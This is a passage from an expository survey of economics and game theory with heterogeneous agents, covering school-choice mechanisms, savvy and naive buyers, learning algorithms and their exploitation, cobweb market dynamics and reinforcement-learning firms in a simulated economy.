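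A sincere family that becomes strategic does at least as well as before, while families that were already strategic do no better and may do worse. A Boston parents' group with about 180 members used to meet to discuss how to rank schools, and its leader opposed the change to deferred acceptance. The theorem suggests a reason for the leader's opposition. It also implies that the group's members would not gain by sharing their advice more widely.

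Some sincere pupils can do better under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. Suppose every family is sincere and schools A and B have one seat each. Two pupils rank A first and a third ranks B first. The Boston mechanism gives the third pupil a final place at B in the first round. Under deferred acceptance, the third pupil could lose that place if the pupil rejected by A applies to B next and has higher priority there.

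The strategic families' advantage is also less clear when many pupils have equal priority and a lottery separates them. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) show that in large random markets of this kind, many sincere and many strategic pupils prefer the Boston mechanism, and many of each prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere, if others know they are. This resembles the stubborn firm's advantage, because rivals have a reason to apply elsewhere when they know a family will certainly apply to a popular school.

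### Who is sincere?

In Boston, nearly one pupil in five ranked two oversubscribed schools first and second, and 27 per cent of these pupils got no place at any school on their list. The pattern suggests that a substantial minority of families did not understand how their rankings affected their chances, although some of these rankings were not mistakes, since a family with high priority at its first choice risks little.

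*Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms* (Dur, Hammond and Morrill, 2018) introduced a direct measure of which pupils were sincere. The data come from Wake County, North Carolina, the fifteenth-largest school district in the United States, according to *Uneven playing fields in school choice* (2018). Strategic pupils were 9.6 percentage points more likely than sincere ones to get a school they wanted. The measure is a proxy, so part of that gap could reflect other differences between the families.

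A laboratory experiment can hold those differences fixed. In Basteck and Mantovani's *Cognitive ability and games of school choice* (2018), participants with lower cognitive ability earned less under the Boston mechanism and ended up at the worst school more often than those with higher ability. Deferred acceptance narrowed the gap and was better for the lower-ability group, but average payoffs were higher under the Boston mechanism.

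These comparisons also assume that the strategic families have found an equilibrium. *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) studies families who start with beliefs about how hard each school is to get into and best-respond. Initially optimistic families reach the deferred-acceptance outcome, but pessimistic ones may cycle among outcomes that leave some pupils worse off than under deferred acceptance and none better off.

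### When informed buyers protect the others

In consumer markets, sellers adjust their prices to the mix of buyers. *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) divides buyers into a savvy share σ and a naive remainder. Savvy buyers do at least as well as naive ones, since they could shop the same way. Naive buyers may gain or lose as σ rises.

Suppose two shops sell an item that every buyer values at £100 and that costs the shops nothing. Savvy buyers go to the cheaper shop, and naive buyers pick one at random. A shop can charge £100 and rely on naive buyers, or cut its price to win the savvy ones too. In equilibrium each shop randomises its price, because its rival could undercut any predictable price. Armstrong's survey takes this model from Hal Varian, and its formulas give the following average prices.

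| Savvy share | Savvy buyers pay | Naive buyers pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | £100 |
| 20% | £76 | £81 |
| 50% | £45 | £55 |
| 90% | £9 | £16 |

Armstrong calls this a *search externality*. Each savvy buyer pushes prices down for everyone, and naive buyers save almost as much as savvy ones without comparing prices. The externality would disappear if the shops could tell the groups apart and charge them different prices, for instance online and in the shop. Savvy buyers would then pay the cost of production and naive buyers would pay £100, however many of each there were.

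More competition doesn't necessarily help naive buyers. With four shops and half the buyers savvy, savvy buyers pay £35 on average and naive buyers pay £65. Each shop is less likely to be the cheapest of four than of two, so it has more reason to concentrate on customers who don't compare prices.

### When naive buyers pay for the others

Now consider a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Naive guests also spend $20 on the minibar, parking and other extras that cost the hotel nothing, while savvy guests avoid these charges. In a competitive market, hotels pass the extra revenue on through a lower room price. If C is the cost of the room and R the extra payment, Armstrong's model gives

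$$P_{\text{savvy}} = C - (1-\sigma)R, \qquad P_{\text{naive}} = C + \sigma R.$$

When half the guests are savvy, they pay $90 and the naive guests pay $110. When 90 per cent are savvy, the two groups pay $98 and $118. Both prices rise with the share of savvy guests because fewer naive guests are subsidising more savvy ones. Armstrong calls this a *ripoff externality*. A naive guest who becomes savvy saves about $20, and everyone else pays slightly more.

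So naive buyers are worst off in the shops when the other buyers are also naive, and in the hotel when the other guests are savvy. In the shops, both groups pay the posted price, and the savvy buyers' choices keep it down. In the hotel, the savvy guests' choices keep down only the room price, because they never pay for the extras.

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a rival hotel can fail to win over naive guests by advertising honest prices. Suppose all guests are naive at first and pay $80 for the room and $20 for the extras. A rival offers everything for $100 and warns travellers about the extras elsewhere. A guest who heeds the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras by bringing a phone or eating out, at an inconvenience worth $10. The total of $90 is less than the rival's $100,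 so the guest stays with the cheaper room. The rival has paid for a warning that benefits only the guest, so no hotel has a reason to issue one.

The effect of more guests becoming savvy also depends on the cost of avoiding extras. The table shows Gabaix and Laibson's equilibrium applied to the hotel under perfect competition.

| Naive share | Room price | Price of extras | Naive guest's total | Savvy guest's total, including inconvenience |
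|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $20 | $100 | – |
| 75% | $85 | $20 | $105 | $95 |
| 55% | $89 | $20 | $109 | $99 |
| 40% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 |

Hotels hide the price of extras as long as more than half the guests are naive. Below that share, they earn more by openly selling extras to everyone for $10 than by selling them only to naive guests for $20, and the cross-subsidy ends. The threshold is the cost of avoiding the extras ($10) divided by the highest price hotels can charge for them ($20). Above it, savvy guests also waste effort avoiding extras that cost hotels nothing to provide, and the total waste grows with the number of savvy guests.

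Armstrong reports that in 2006 about 30 per cent of British banks' revenue from current accounts came from charges for unauthorised overdrafts. Three-quarters of account holders paid no such charges, while 1.4 million customers paid more than £500 each. The majority enjoyed free banking partly at the minority's expense, so they had a reason to oppose limits on the charges.

### What survives when some agents are irrational

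Economists often judge markets by *Pareto efficiency*, which means that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. A competitive market normally achieves it if everyone is rational and takes prices as given. Mandler (2013), in *Irrationality-proofness*, finds that one irrational agent is enough to destroy this property.

Suppose Ann owns four apples and Bob owns four pears, and each values a bundle at the number of apples times the number of pears. If both are rational, one apple trades for one pear, and each ends up with two of each fruit, worth 4. If Bob instead spends three-quarters of his money on pears out of habit, the price of a pear rises to two apples. Ann ends up with two apples and one pear, worth 2, and Bob with two apples and three pears, worth 6. Both would gain if Ann then gave Bob half an apple for half a pear, which would raise the values to 2.25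 and 6.25. The market doesn't produce this trade because Bob doesn't choose the best bundle he can afford.

Bob's mistake also makes him richer than he would be if everyone were rational, much as stubbornness helped the firm that produced 6. By keeping so many pears, he drives up the price of the ones he sells. It is still a mistake, because at that price he could have had four apples and two pears, worth 8.

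Mandler proves that a weaker guarantee holds however many agents are irrational. If the rational agents left the market and shared out only what they own, they couldn't make one of themselves better off than in the market without making another worse off. At the market prices, any bundle that a rational agent prefers to her own costs more than she can spend, or she would have bought it. A better allocation for the rational agents as a group would therefore cost more than everything they own. Ann, for example, would have four apples and no pears if she left, a bundle she values at 0. The guarantee doesn't protect her from losing half of what she would have had if Bob were rational, or protect Bob from his own mistakes.

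Irrational firms can do less damage than irrational consumers. In Mandler's model, if the rational firms have technology at least as good and doubling all inputs doubles output, competition removes the profit an inefficient firm would need to cover its losses, so production stays efficient. Schipper rejects a similar view, but Mandler's firms take prices as given, and Schipper's optimizers lose ground because they don't. Mandler also warns that compensating firms for a reform, for instance with free carbon permits, can keep inefficient firms in business.

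Irrational players more easily disrupt games designed to reproduce the market's outcome. In one well-known design, equilibrium usually doesn't exist if even one player is irrational. Mandler constructs other games that keep the weaker guarantee, but their rational players typically end up with only their own resources and so gain nothing from the irrational ones. In a market, rational agents usually do better by trading with irrational agents than by leaving.

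### Rules that protect heuristic agents

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for pupils, so the sincere heuristic is a best response and a family doesn't need to know anything about other families. Boston's school authorities gave this as a reason for the change in 2005, arguing that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field".

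Such a rule protects people who tell the truth, but many don't. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents as participants. Parents often misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance and under two alternatives that reward manipulation, and their rankings were not significantly more truthful under deferred acceptance. In the three-pupil example, if N's family plays safe by ranking C first under deferred acceptance, N gets C and loses a place at B. The mechanism can't prevent this, so families also need to know, and believe, that ranking schools truthfully is safe.

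Outside the laboratory, *Banning the Boston Mechanism in Britain* examines England's national ban on the mechanism. Schools that had used it to attract high-performing pupils took more disadvantaged and low-performing pupils after the ban. This change in intake doesn't by itself show that sincere families got places they preferred.

Deferred acceptance removes advantages that come from outside options as well as from skill. *Centralized School Choice with Unequal Outside* finds that pupils with an alternative outside the system were more likely to list popular, highly rated schools under the Boston mechanism, and that this difference disappeared after a switch to deferred acceptance. Under the Boston mechanism, a family that can fall back on a private school, for example, can take a bigger risk with its first choice than an equally well-informed family without that option.

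The Boston mechanism can produce higher average payoffs than deferred acceptance, partly because applying to a popular school is risky, which discourages families who only slightly prefer it. Deferred acceptance gives them no reason to hold back. Basteck and Mantovani's *Aiding Applicants* therefore considers keeping the Boston mechanism and helping the less sophisticated applicants.

A mechanism is strategy-proof if each rational agent has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Mandler shows that in markets where people trade goods, no strategy-proof mechanism can give rational agents even his weaker guarantee.

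In consumer markets, the right protection depends on the kind of externality. Capping the price of hotel extras at $10 would remove the reason to avoid them, and every guest would pay $100 in total. If three-quarters of guests were naive, each naive guest would save $5 and each savvy guest would lose $5. A cap on the price itself can backfire where naive buyers depend on savvy ones. In Armstrong's example with two shops, about 95 per cent of buyers compare prices, at a cost of £5 each. Buyers spend about £10 on average, including the effort, but an unlucky one can pay close to £100. If a regulator caps the price at £25, comparing prices is no longer worth £5 to anyone. Both shops then charge £25, and their combined profit rises about fivefold.

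## Whether learning settles down when agents learn differently

Comparing what each group earns in equilibrium assumes that the agents have reached one. Agents who have to learn what to do may reach an equilibrium, but most proofs of this apply only when they all learn by the same rule. A single player who learns differently, or doesn't learn at all, can lead the others to a different outcome or keep them from settling on one.

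### Content and discontent players

Shah and Marden examine a welfare-maximising algorithm in which players never communicate and each sees only her own past actions and payoffs. Learning rules that use so little information are called *completely uncoupled*. An engineer might want one for a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it and nobody has an accurate model of the effect.

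Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each player remembers a baseline action and the payoff it brought, and is either content or discontent. A round has three steps.

1. A content player repeats her baseline action, but with a tiny probability ε^c she experiments with another one. Here ε is a small number and c is at least the number of players. A discontent player picks an action at random.
2. A content player who repeats her baseline action and gets her baseline payoff again stays content.
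3. Every other player takes her latest action and payoff u as her new baseline. With probability ε^(1−u) she is now content, and otherwise she is discontent.

A high payoff makes a player more likely to be content. The players settle on an outcome only if they all become content at about the same time, so their probabilities multiply. With two players, the product is

$$\varepsilon^{1-u_1}\times\varepsilon^{1-u_2}=\varepsilon^{2-(u_1+u_2)},$$

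which depends only on the sum of their payoffs. The outcome with the largest sum is the easiest to settle on, and its advantage grows as ε shrinks. This is why the algorithm maximises welfare in the long run if everybody uses it. The theorem covers *interdependent* games, in which any group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside it.

Shah and Marden's main example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose A (cooperate) or B (defect). They earn 0.5 each if both choose A and 0.2 each if both choose B. If only one chooses B, she earns 0.8 and the other earns 0. Mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff, 1.0, so two players who use the algorithm learn to cooperate, although each could gain by defecting.

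The two players may need a very long time. With ε = 0.01, they are only about 2.5 times as likely to settle on mutual cooperation as on a given outcome where one exploits the other. Raising that ratio to 100 requires ε = 10⁻¹⁰, and each player would then experiment about once in 10²⁰ rounds.

### One player who doesn't learn

Suppose one of the two players is confused and picks an action by coin toss every round. The other player's payoff keeps changing even when she repeats her baseline action, so she repeatedly becomes discontent and chooses at random. In the long run all four outcomes occur equally often, and each player averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The learning player would earn more, 0.5 on average, by always defecting instead of following the algorithm.

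A stubborn player who always cooperates causes a different problem. She takes the action that the best outcome requires, but her contentment no longer affects where the pair settles. Only the learner's payoff matters, so the learner defects and gets 0.8 while the cooperator gets 0. Against a stubborn defector, the learner also defects, and the sum of their payoffs drops to 0.4.

Shah and Marden show that with more players, the learners may not maximise even the sum of their own payoffs. In a three-player game where player 3 is stuck on B, the other two face these payoffs.

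| Player 1, player 2 | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.9 |
| B, A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The best outcome for the pair is A, B. But player 1's payoff depends only on her own action, so nothing player 2 does can make her discontent. She settles on B because it raises her payoff by 0.1, even though it lowers player 2's payoff by as much as 0.8. This wouldn't happen if player 3 also used the algorithm, because his reactions would make player 1's payoff depend on whether the others were content.

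This example also leads to the first impossibility theorem. If player 2's payoff at A, B is changed from 0.9 to 0, player 1 should choose B instead of A. But player 1 sees the same payoffs in both games, 0 whenever she plays A and 0.1 whenever she plays B. No completely uncoupled algorithm can make her play A in one game and B in the other, so none works with a stubborn player in every interdependent game. The proof for a confused player is shorter, since that player chooses by tossing a coin and no algorithm used by the others can make the coin land on cooperation every time.

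The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every game, but learning may still succeed in a particular one. The result also depends on the players seeing so little. If player 2 could tell player 1 what she was losing, the argument would fail. Shah and Marden suggest communication or coordination as a possible remedy.

### Players who distort their payoffs

A player who understands the algorithm can exploit it. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma follows the algorithm exactly but gives it false payoffs: 0.9 instead of 0.8, 0.02 instead of 0.5 and 0.01 instead of 0.2.

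| Player 1, player 2 | True payoffs | True sum | Player 1's false payoff | Sum with the false payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| A, B | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B, A | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| B, B | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The pair now settles on (B, A), where player 1 earns 0.8 and player 2 earns nothing. Player 2 can't detect the trick, because she would see the same things if the false payoffs were real.

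The second impossibility theorem generalises this. Any completely uncoupled algorithm that maximises the sum of payoffs in every interdependent game must also maximise it in the game with the false payoffs. It will therefore lead the players to B, A, so in at least one game some player gains by abandoning the honest version. Nobody gains this way in some other games, for instance when all players always have identical payoffs, because the outcome with the highest total is then also the best for each player.

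If both players use these false payoffs, their sum is highest when exactly one player defects. By symmetry, they spend half their time at each of these two outcomes and average 0.4, less than the 0.5 they would get if both were honest. But an honest player facing a dishonest one gets 0, so each player does better by being dishonest, whatever the other does, and the choice of learning rule becomes a prisoner's dilemma too.

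Shah and Marden also describe subtler and more powerful deviations. A player can make herself harder to satisfy by replacing ε^(1−u) with ε^(b(1−u)) and choosing a larger b than everyone else. If her b is twice the other player's, her payoff counts double. Mutual cooperation then scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 and exploitation scores 2 × 0.8 + 0 = 1.6, so she gets her 0.8 again. Since b can't exceed 1, this fails when the other player already uses b = 1. Another algorithm, which makes its user abandon any payoff below her highest possible one, works even then. It secures its user's favourite outcome in any interdependent game where the others use the original algorithm.

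### Exploiting a no-regret learner

Selfish learning rules can be exploited too. A player's *regret* is how much more she would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A *no-regret* algorithm brings her average regret per round to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do.

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan show that a player who knows her opponent uses a no-regret algorithm can, under mild conditions, secure roughly what she would get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the opponent best-respond. She does this by playing that strategy in every round. A no-regret learner facing a constant strategy must end up best-responding almost all the time, or its regret would grow.

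In the market with two firms, for example, the stubborn firm that always produces 6 can earn its 18 even if the rival doesn't know its output at first, because a no-regret rival will learn to produce 3. The firm could then earn 20.25 for a while by cutting its output to 4.5, but it keeps producing 6 because the rival would learn to produce more. The firm is therefore best-responding to the way the rival learns rather than to the rival's current output.

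Deng and colleagues prove that the exploiter can't do better than she would by committing to a strategy if the learner has only two actions, but sometimes can if the learner has three or more. In the following game, adapted from theirs, the first number in each cell is the exploiter's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
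| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants to play Down while the learner plays Right. But if she commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle. If she commits to playing it half the time or less, she earns nothing on average when the learner plays Right. Commitment therefore earns her at most 0.

Now suppose the learner uses fictitious play, always picking the action with the highest total payoff so far. Common no-regret algorithms behave almost the same way whenever one action has a clear lead. Over 1,000 rounds, the exploiter can do the following.

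| Rounds | Exploiter plays | Learner plays | Exploiter earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 |

By round 500, Middle's total payoff is −500, so the learner needs another 500 rounds to consider it worth playing. The exploiter earns 0.9 per round on average and the learner earns nothing. Yet the learner has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the 1,000 rounds.

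A stricter standard, *swap regret*, reveals the mistake. It measures what the learner would have gained by replacing every play of one action with another. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned an extra 450. Deng and colleagues show that an exploiter can get no more than the value of commitment against a learner with no swap regret. Yishay Mansour and colleagues later showed that no weaker guarantee is enough, because if an algorithm can have substantial swap regret, an exploiter can beat that value in some game.

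All this requires the exploiter to know the learner's payoffs and noticeably affect them. One driver among 8,000 can't influence what the rest of the fleet learns, but a company that controls a large share of the taxis might.

### Players who act once, in turn

Many people arrive, see what earlier arrivals have done, choose once and leave, so they never get a second round in which to learn. Vyas and colleagues study this process in *Multi-type random game dynamics*. Each arrival has a random type, which determines how they respond to the shares of earlier arrivals who chose each action. As the crowd grows, each newcomer changes those shares less.

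With two actions, the shares always converge, whatever the mix of types. The state of the population is then a single number, the share choosing the first action. For the population to cycle, this share would have to rise through some level and later fall through it. But newcomers respond to that level the same way each time, so on average they push the share in the same direction.

In the two-zone taxi city with 60 per cent herders, this process leads to one of the two equilibria. The herders go to whichever zone most drivers have chosen so far, so zone A's share settles at 75 per cent if that zone is A and at 40 per cent if it is B. The choices of a few early drivers can therefore determine whether the fleet earns 800 or 720.

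With three or more actions, the shares can cycle forever. Vyas and colleagues' example has three queues for the same service. The standard queue is free and may be crowded, the moderate queue charges a fee and is less affected by crowding, and the premium queue charges the most and has no crowding at all. Some customers choose the lowest total cost. Others compare themselves with the people in the other queues. They feel superior to the standard queue when they are in the moderate one and to the moderate queue when they are in the premium one, but they also feel that standard customers have outsmarted premium customers by paying nothing. If S, M and P are the shares in the three queues, a comparing customer values them at

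$$u_{\text{standard}}=P-M,\qquad u_{\text{moderate}}=S-cP,\qquad u_{\text{premium}}=M-S,$$

where c is at least 1 and measures how much a moderate customer minds the premium queue.

Suppose all customers are of the comparing type, c is 2, and the first 300 are evenly divided. The following then happens, give or take a customer or two at each switch.

| Customers so far | Standard | Moderate | Premium | The next arrivals choose |
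|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Standard |
| 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 | Moderate |
| 500 | 200 | 200 | 100 | Premium |
| 600 | 200 | 200 | 200 | Standard |
| 800 | 400 | 200 | 200 | Moderate |

Each cycle takes twice as many customers as the one before, and the standard queue's share keeps moving between a third and a half. In simulations of a different game, Vyas and colleagues also saw cycles that became longer but never died out.

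Cost-conscious customers dampen the cycles. Vyas and colleagues set the fees so that each queue would cost the same if everyone joined it, and assume that the moderate queue removes more than half the cost of crowding. If 60 per cent of customers are comparers, play can then settle with the cost-conscious in the standard queue and the comparers in the moderate one. A comparer values the moderate queue at 0.4 and the premium queue at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she stays. With 70 per cent comparers, the values are 0.3 and 0.4, so she moves to the premium queue. The two values are equal at two-thirds, and cycles are possible only above that share.

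A third type of customer, the crowd-avoider, joins whichever queue is least popular. Crowd-avoiders lower the share of comparers above which cycles are possible from two-thirds to one-half, although one might expect them to even out the queues. For example, in a population of 60 per cent comparers and 40 per cent cost-conscious customers, cycles would become possible if half of the cost-conscious customers became crowd-avoiders.

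Cycles are not certain even above these thresholds. If all customers are comparers and c is 1, the values are those of rock-paper-scissors and the process is the same as fictitious play, which is known to converge in that game. Each queue ends up with a third of the customers. When cycles do occur, it is because the comparers rank the queues in a circle, not because customers are irrational. Vyas and colleagues class the comparers as rational, since they maximise a utility function, and cycles can arise without any crowd-avoiders.

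### Producers who switch rules

So far each agent has kept one rule. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) lets producers choose between a rational price forecast, which costs money, and a free naive one, which assumes that the last price will continue. Producers prefer whichever rule has recently earned more after costs. The share of producers using each rule follows the logit formula of quantal response, in which the parameter β, the *intensity of choice*, measures how readily producers switch.

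Their example is a *cobweb* market, in which producers must decide how much to grow before they know the price. Suppose demand per producer is 30 minus the price, and a producer who expects a price of p grows 2p. The market is in equilibrium at a price of 10. If all producers are naive and the price is 10.10, they grow 20.2 and the price falls to 9.80. They then grow 19.6, the price rises to 10.40, and the swings keep doubling.

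Rational producers foresee the actual price, including the effect of the naive producers, so they grow less when the others grow too much. If a share n of producers is rational and x is the difference between the price and 10, then

$$x_{t+1}=-\frac{2(1-n)}{1+2n}\,x_t .$$

The swings shrink if more than a quarter of producers are rational. But when prices are steady, the naive forecast is correct and costs nothing, so a rational forecast isn't worth buying. If the rational forecast costs 1 (producers earn about 100 per period), the rational share in a steady market is 1/(1 + e^β). When β exceeds 1.1, this share is below a quarter and the steady price is unstable.

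The next table shows the market with β = 5, starting from a price of 10.10 after a calm period. The last column shows how much more a rational producer earned than a naive one, before subtracting the cost of the forecast.

| Period | Price | Share buying the forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.80 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 10.38 | 1% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9.31 | 3% | 1.14 |
| 4 | 10.20 | 67% | 0.78 |
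| 5 | 9.80 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 10.38 | 1% | 0.33 |
| 7 | 9.32 | 3% | 1.12 |
| 8 | 10.21 | 64% | 0.80 |

Here prices nearly repeat every four periods. Brock and Hommes show that if naive forecasting makes the market unstable and rational forecasts are costly, a high enough intensity of choice leads to chaos, in which prices never settle into a repeating pattern.

Brock and Hommes (1995) suggest in a working-paper version of *Rational Routes to Randomness* that such dynamics "may be a feature of a fully rational notion of equilibrium". That description makes the producers sound more rational than they are. They forecast rationally if they buy the forecast, but they decide whether to buy it based on past results. In the table, almost nobody buys it in period 3, when it is worth more than its cost of 1, and two-thirds buy it in period 4, when it is worth less.

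Each producer who buys the forecast also creates an externality, because she helps to steady the price for everyone but the others don't pay her for it. If the forecast were free, half of the producers would use it in a steady market and the price would be stable at any β.

Adding forecasting options or rational agents can help stabilise a market, but not always. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, added *adaptive* forecasts, which adjust only part of the way towards the latest price. These can stabilise an otherwise unstable market if they are free and give enough weight to older prices, but the market remains unstable if they cost sufficiently more than naive forecasts. Naimzada and Pireddu (2020) found that adding rational agents to a related cobweb model makes the steady price stable under a wider range of conditions,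 but also allows chaos and several different long-run patterns for the same market.

There is some evidence that people switch between forecasting methods. In *The Theory of Rationally Heterogeneous Expectations*, Branch compared the inflation forecasts that American households gave in a University of Michigan survey with a naive forecast, an adaptive one and a statistical model with several variables, which stood in for rational expectations. The share of households whose answers fitted a method fell when its errors grew relative to the others'. Households were also slow to switch, abandoning a method only when its errors passed some threshold. Branch had to infer the methods from the numbers people reported, and the survey can't show whether their switching destabilised inflation.

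### Guarantees that allow for differences

Several convergence theorems concern "heterogeneous" agents, but the word means different things in different papers. In *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), agents belong to large populations on a network and play two-player games against members of neighbouring populations. Each agent tracks its average regret for each action it could have played and chooses by the logit rule. Agents in the same population start with different regrets. Because regret is averaged over all rounds, these starting values matter less over time, and the variance within a population falls in proportion to 1/t². After ten rounds, the standard deviation is a tenth of what it was at the start.

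Hu and colleagues prove that the populations converge to a quantal response equilibrium if the game is a (weighted) zero-sum game or has a potential function. If there are several equilibria, the populations' initial differences may still affect which one they reach. But the theorem assumes that all agents use the same rule and receive the same feedback, so it doesn't cover a population in which some agents toss coins or copy the majority. The convergence proofs by Jeloka and colleagues for large populations with noisy choices allow even less variation among agents, since they assume that all agents follow the same policy.

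Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, allow lasting differences in agents' attitudes to risk. Agents meet in random pairs and choose A or B. Each earns 4 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the agent who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 3. Everyone would be best off if all chose A, but choosing A is risky because it could earn nothing. In one example, 30 per cent of agents are risk-seeking and prefer A once 2 per cent of the population chooses it. The other 70 per cent are risk-averse and prefer A only when more than 88 per cent choose it.

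If agents revise their choices one at a time, each best-responding by her own attitude to risk, play always settles. The proof uses a function that, like a potential function, rises with every such revision. But play can settle with the risk-seekers choosing A and the risk-averse choosing B. The risk-seekers then average 1.2 and the risk-averse 2.3. The overall average is 1.97, less than half of what they would get if everyone chose A and slightly less than the 2 they would get if everyone chose B. If agents also make rare mistakes, a large population with these attitudes spends almost all its time in this divided state. Mohammadi and colleagues show that a planner can move the population to A by making enough agents more risk-seeking, but not by changing only a few agents drastically.

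A few guarantees hold even when agents use entirely different learning rules. The theorem on two actions and players who act in turn covers any mixture of types. In one-shot congestion games, rational agents can still reach an equilibrium among themselves if the heuristic agents don't react to them.

No-regret learning needs even less agreement, since each player's guarantee holds whatever the others do. If all players use no-regret algorithms, even different ones, their average joint behaviour approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would have gained by sticking to one action throughout. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies also approach a Nash equilibrium. However, Hu and colleagues point out that play from round to round can still be chaotic, even in a zero-sum game with two players and two actions.

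A coarse correlated equilibrium can also give players very unequal payoffs. In the 1,000-round game, the learner had no regret, and neither did the exploiter, who would have earned the same 900 by playing Down every time against the learner's actual choices. The result is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although the exploiter earned 0.9 per round and the learner earned nothing.

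## Trained agents among rule-following agents in simulated and real markets

Anyone can check a best response in the 1,000-round game by hand, because each round has only six possible outcomes. This is impossible in an economy with more than a thousand agents, so researchers train some agents, leave the rest on fixed rules, and observe what happens to both groups.

### A few learning firms in a simulated economy

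In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues start from an existing model with 1,000 workers, 20 firms that make machines, 100 firms that make consumer goods, and a bank that lends to firms. In each period, every consumer visits a few randomly chosen firms, buys from the cheapest first, and goes on to the next if any money is left. Unsold goods go to waste.

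The consumer-goods firms adjust one thing at a time, following a simple rule.

| | Price below the market average | Price at or above the average |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sold everything | Raise the price | Raise output |
| Firm has unsold goods | Cut output | Cut the price |

Brusatin and colleagues replaced between 1 and 20 of these 100 firms with learners. A learner sees the same two signals as the others, its price relative to the average and its output relative to demand, and chooses percentage changes in price and output. Its reward is its profit after inflation, or −100 if it goes bankrupt. It uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimated long-run reward for every combination of situation and action. After each period the learner updates one entry:

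$$\text{new estimate} = 0.9 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.1 \times (\text{reward} + 0.95 \times \text{best estimate for the next situation}).$$

If the old estimate was 50, the profit is 10 and the best estimate for the next situation is 60, the new estimate is 51.7. The learner acts at random at first and gradually relies more on its table over 100 training runs of 5,000 periods each.

A single learner's strategy depends on how many firms each consumer visits. With two visits per consumer, about 20 of the 1,000 workers reach any given firm, and each can buy from only one other firm. The learner then produces very little and charges very high prices, which Brusatin and colleagues call *market power*. With five visits, the learner switches to *dumping*. It keeps its price just below its competitors' prices, produces a lot and takes their customers.

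The third strategy appears when three or more learners share one table and so follow the same policy. They produce moderate amounts and charge about the market price. Brusatin and colleagues call this *perfect competition*, though they admit this stretches the term.

When each learner has its own table, three learners can all keep dumping, and they earn far more than three that share a table. With four or more learners, some dump while others charge the market price, and with 15 or more, a few adopt the market-power strategy. So the switch to competitive pricing at three learners comes partly from sharing a policy, not just from the number of rational firms. Both outcomes may be equilibria, or neither may be.

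### Profits, output and stability

The next table summarises the results when each consumer visits five firms. Brusatin and colleagues give the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

| Learning firms | Learners' profits | Total output, compared with no learners | Swings in output, compared with no learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, shared table | High | Higher | Larger |
| 3 to 20, shared table | Much lower, and falling as their number grows | Higher, with the peak at 7 to 15 learners | Smaller |
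| Several, separate tables | Higher than with a shared table | Higher | Larger than with a shared table, but shrinking as their number grows |

Learners always earned more than the rule-following firms. Dumping also made those firms more likely to go bankrupt, which explains the larger swings in output.

Brusatin and colleagues also tested a sudden 30 per cent rise in consumers' propensity to spend. With seven learners, the economy met the extra demand faster and with less inflation than without them, especially when the learners shared a table.

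The paper's summary states that more rational firms always improve total output, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* repeats this, but the results support a narrower claim. Every number of learners tried raised output above the level without learners, but output was highest with 7, 10 or 15 learners, not 20. All the output results also assume that consumers visit five firms. When consumers visit only two, a learner profits by producing very little, so the effect on total output could be smaller or even negative. The paper reports no measure of consumers' welfare, so the results don't show who benefits from higher output.

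### Are the learners "fully rational"?

Brusatin and colleagues' "fully rational" learners are at most approximate best responders to the actual population. They see two rounded numbers but not their rivals' finances or plans, so a firm with a better view of the market might earn more. They also don't maximise profit alone, because they are penalised for bankruptcy.

A further difficulty is that learning agents make each other's environment unstable, as *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024) notes. A firm may learn to undercut a rival that has since changed its own prices. Elsewhere in the paper, Brusatin and colleagues more cautiously describe the result as a policy that approximates a best response. One could test this by holding all the other firms' policies fixed and checking whether a new learner with better information earns more than the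 old one did, much as a planner can check SoFA's policy.

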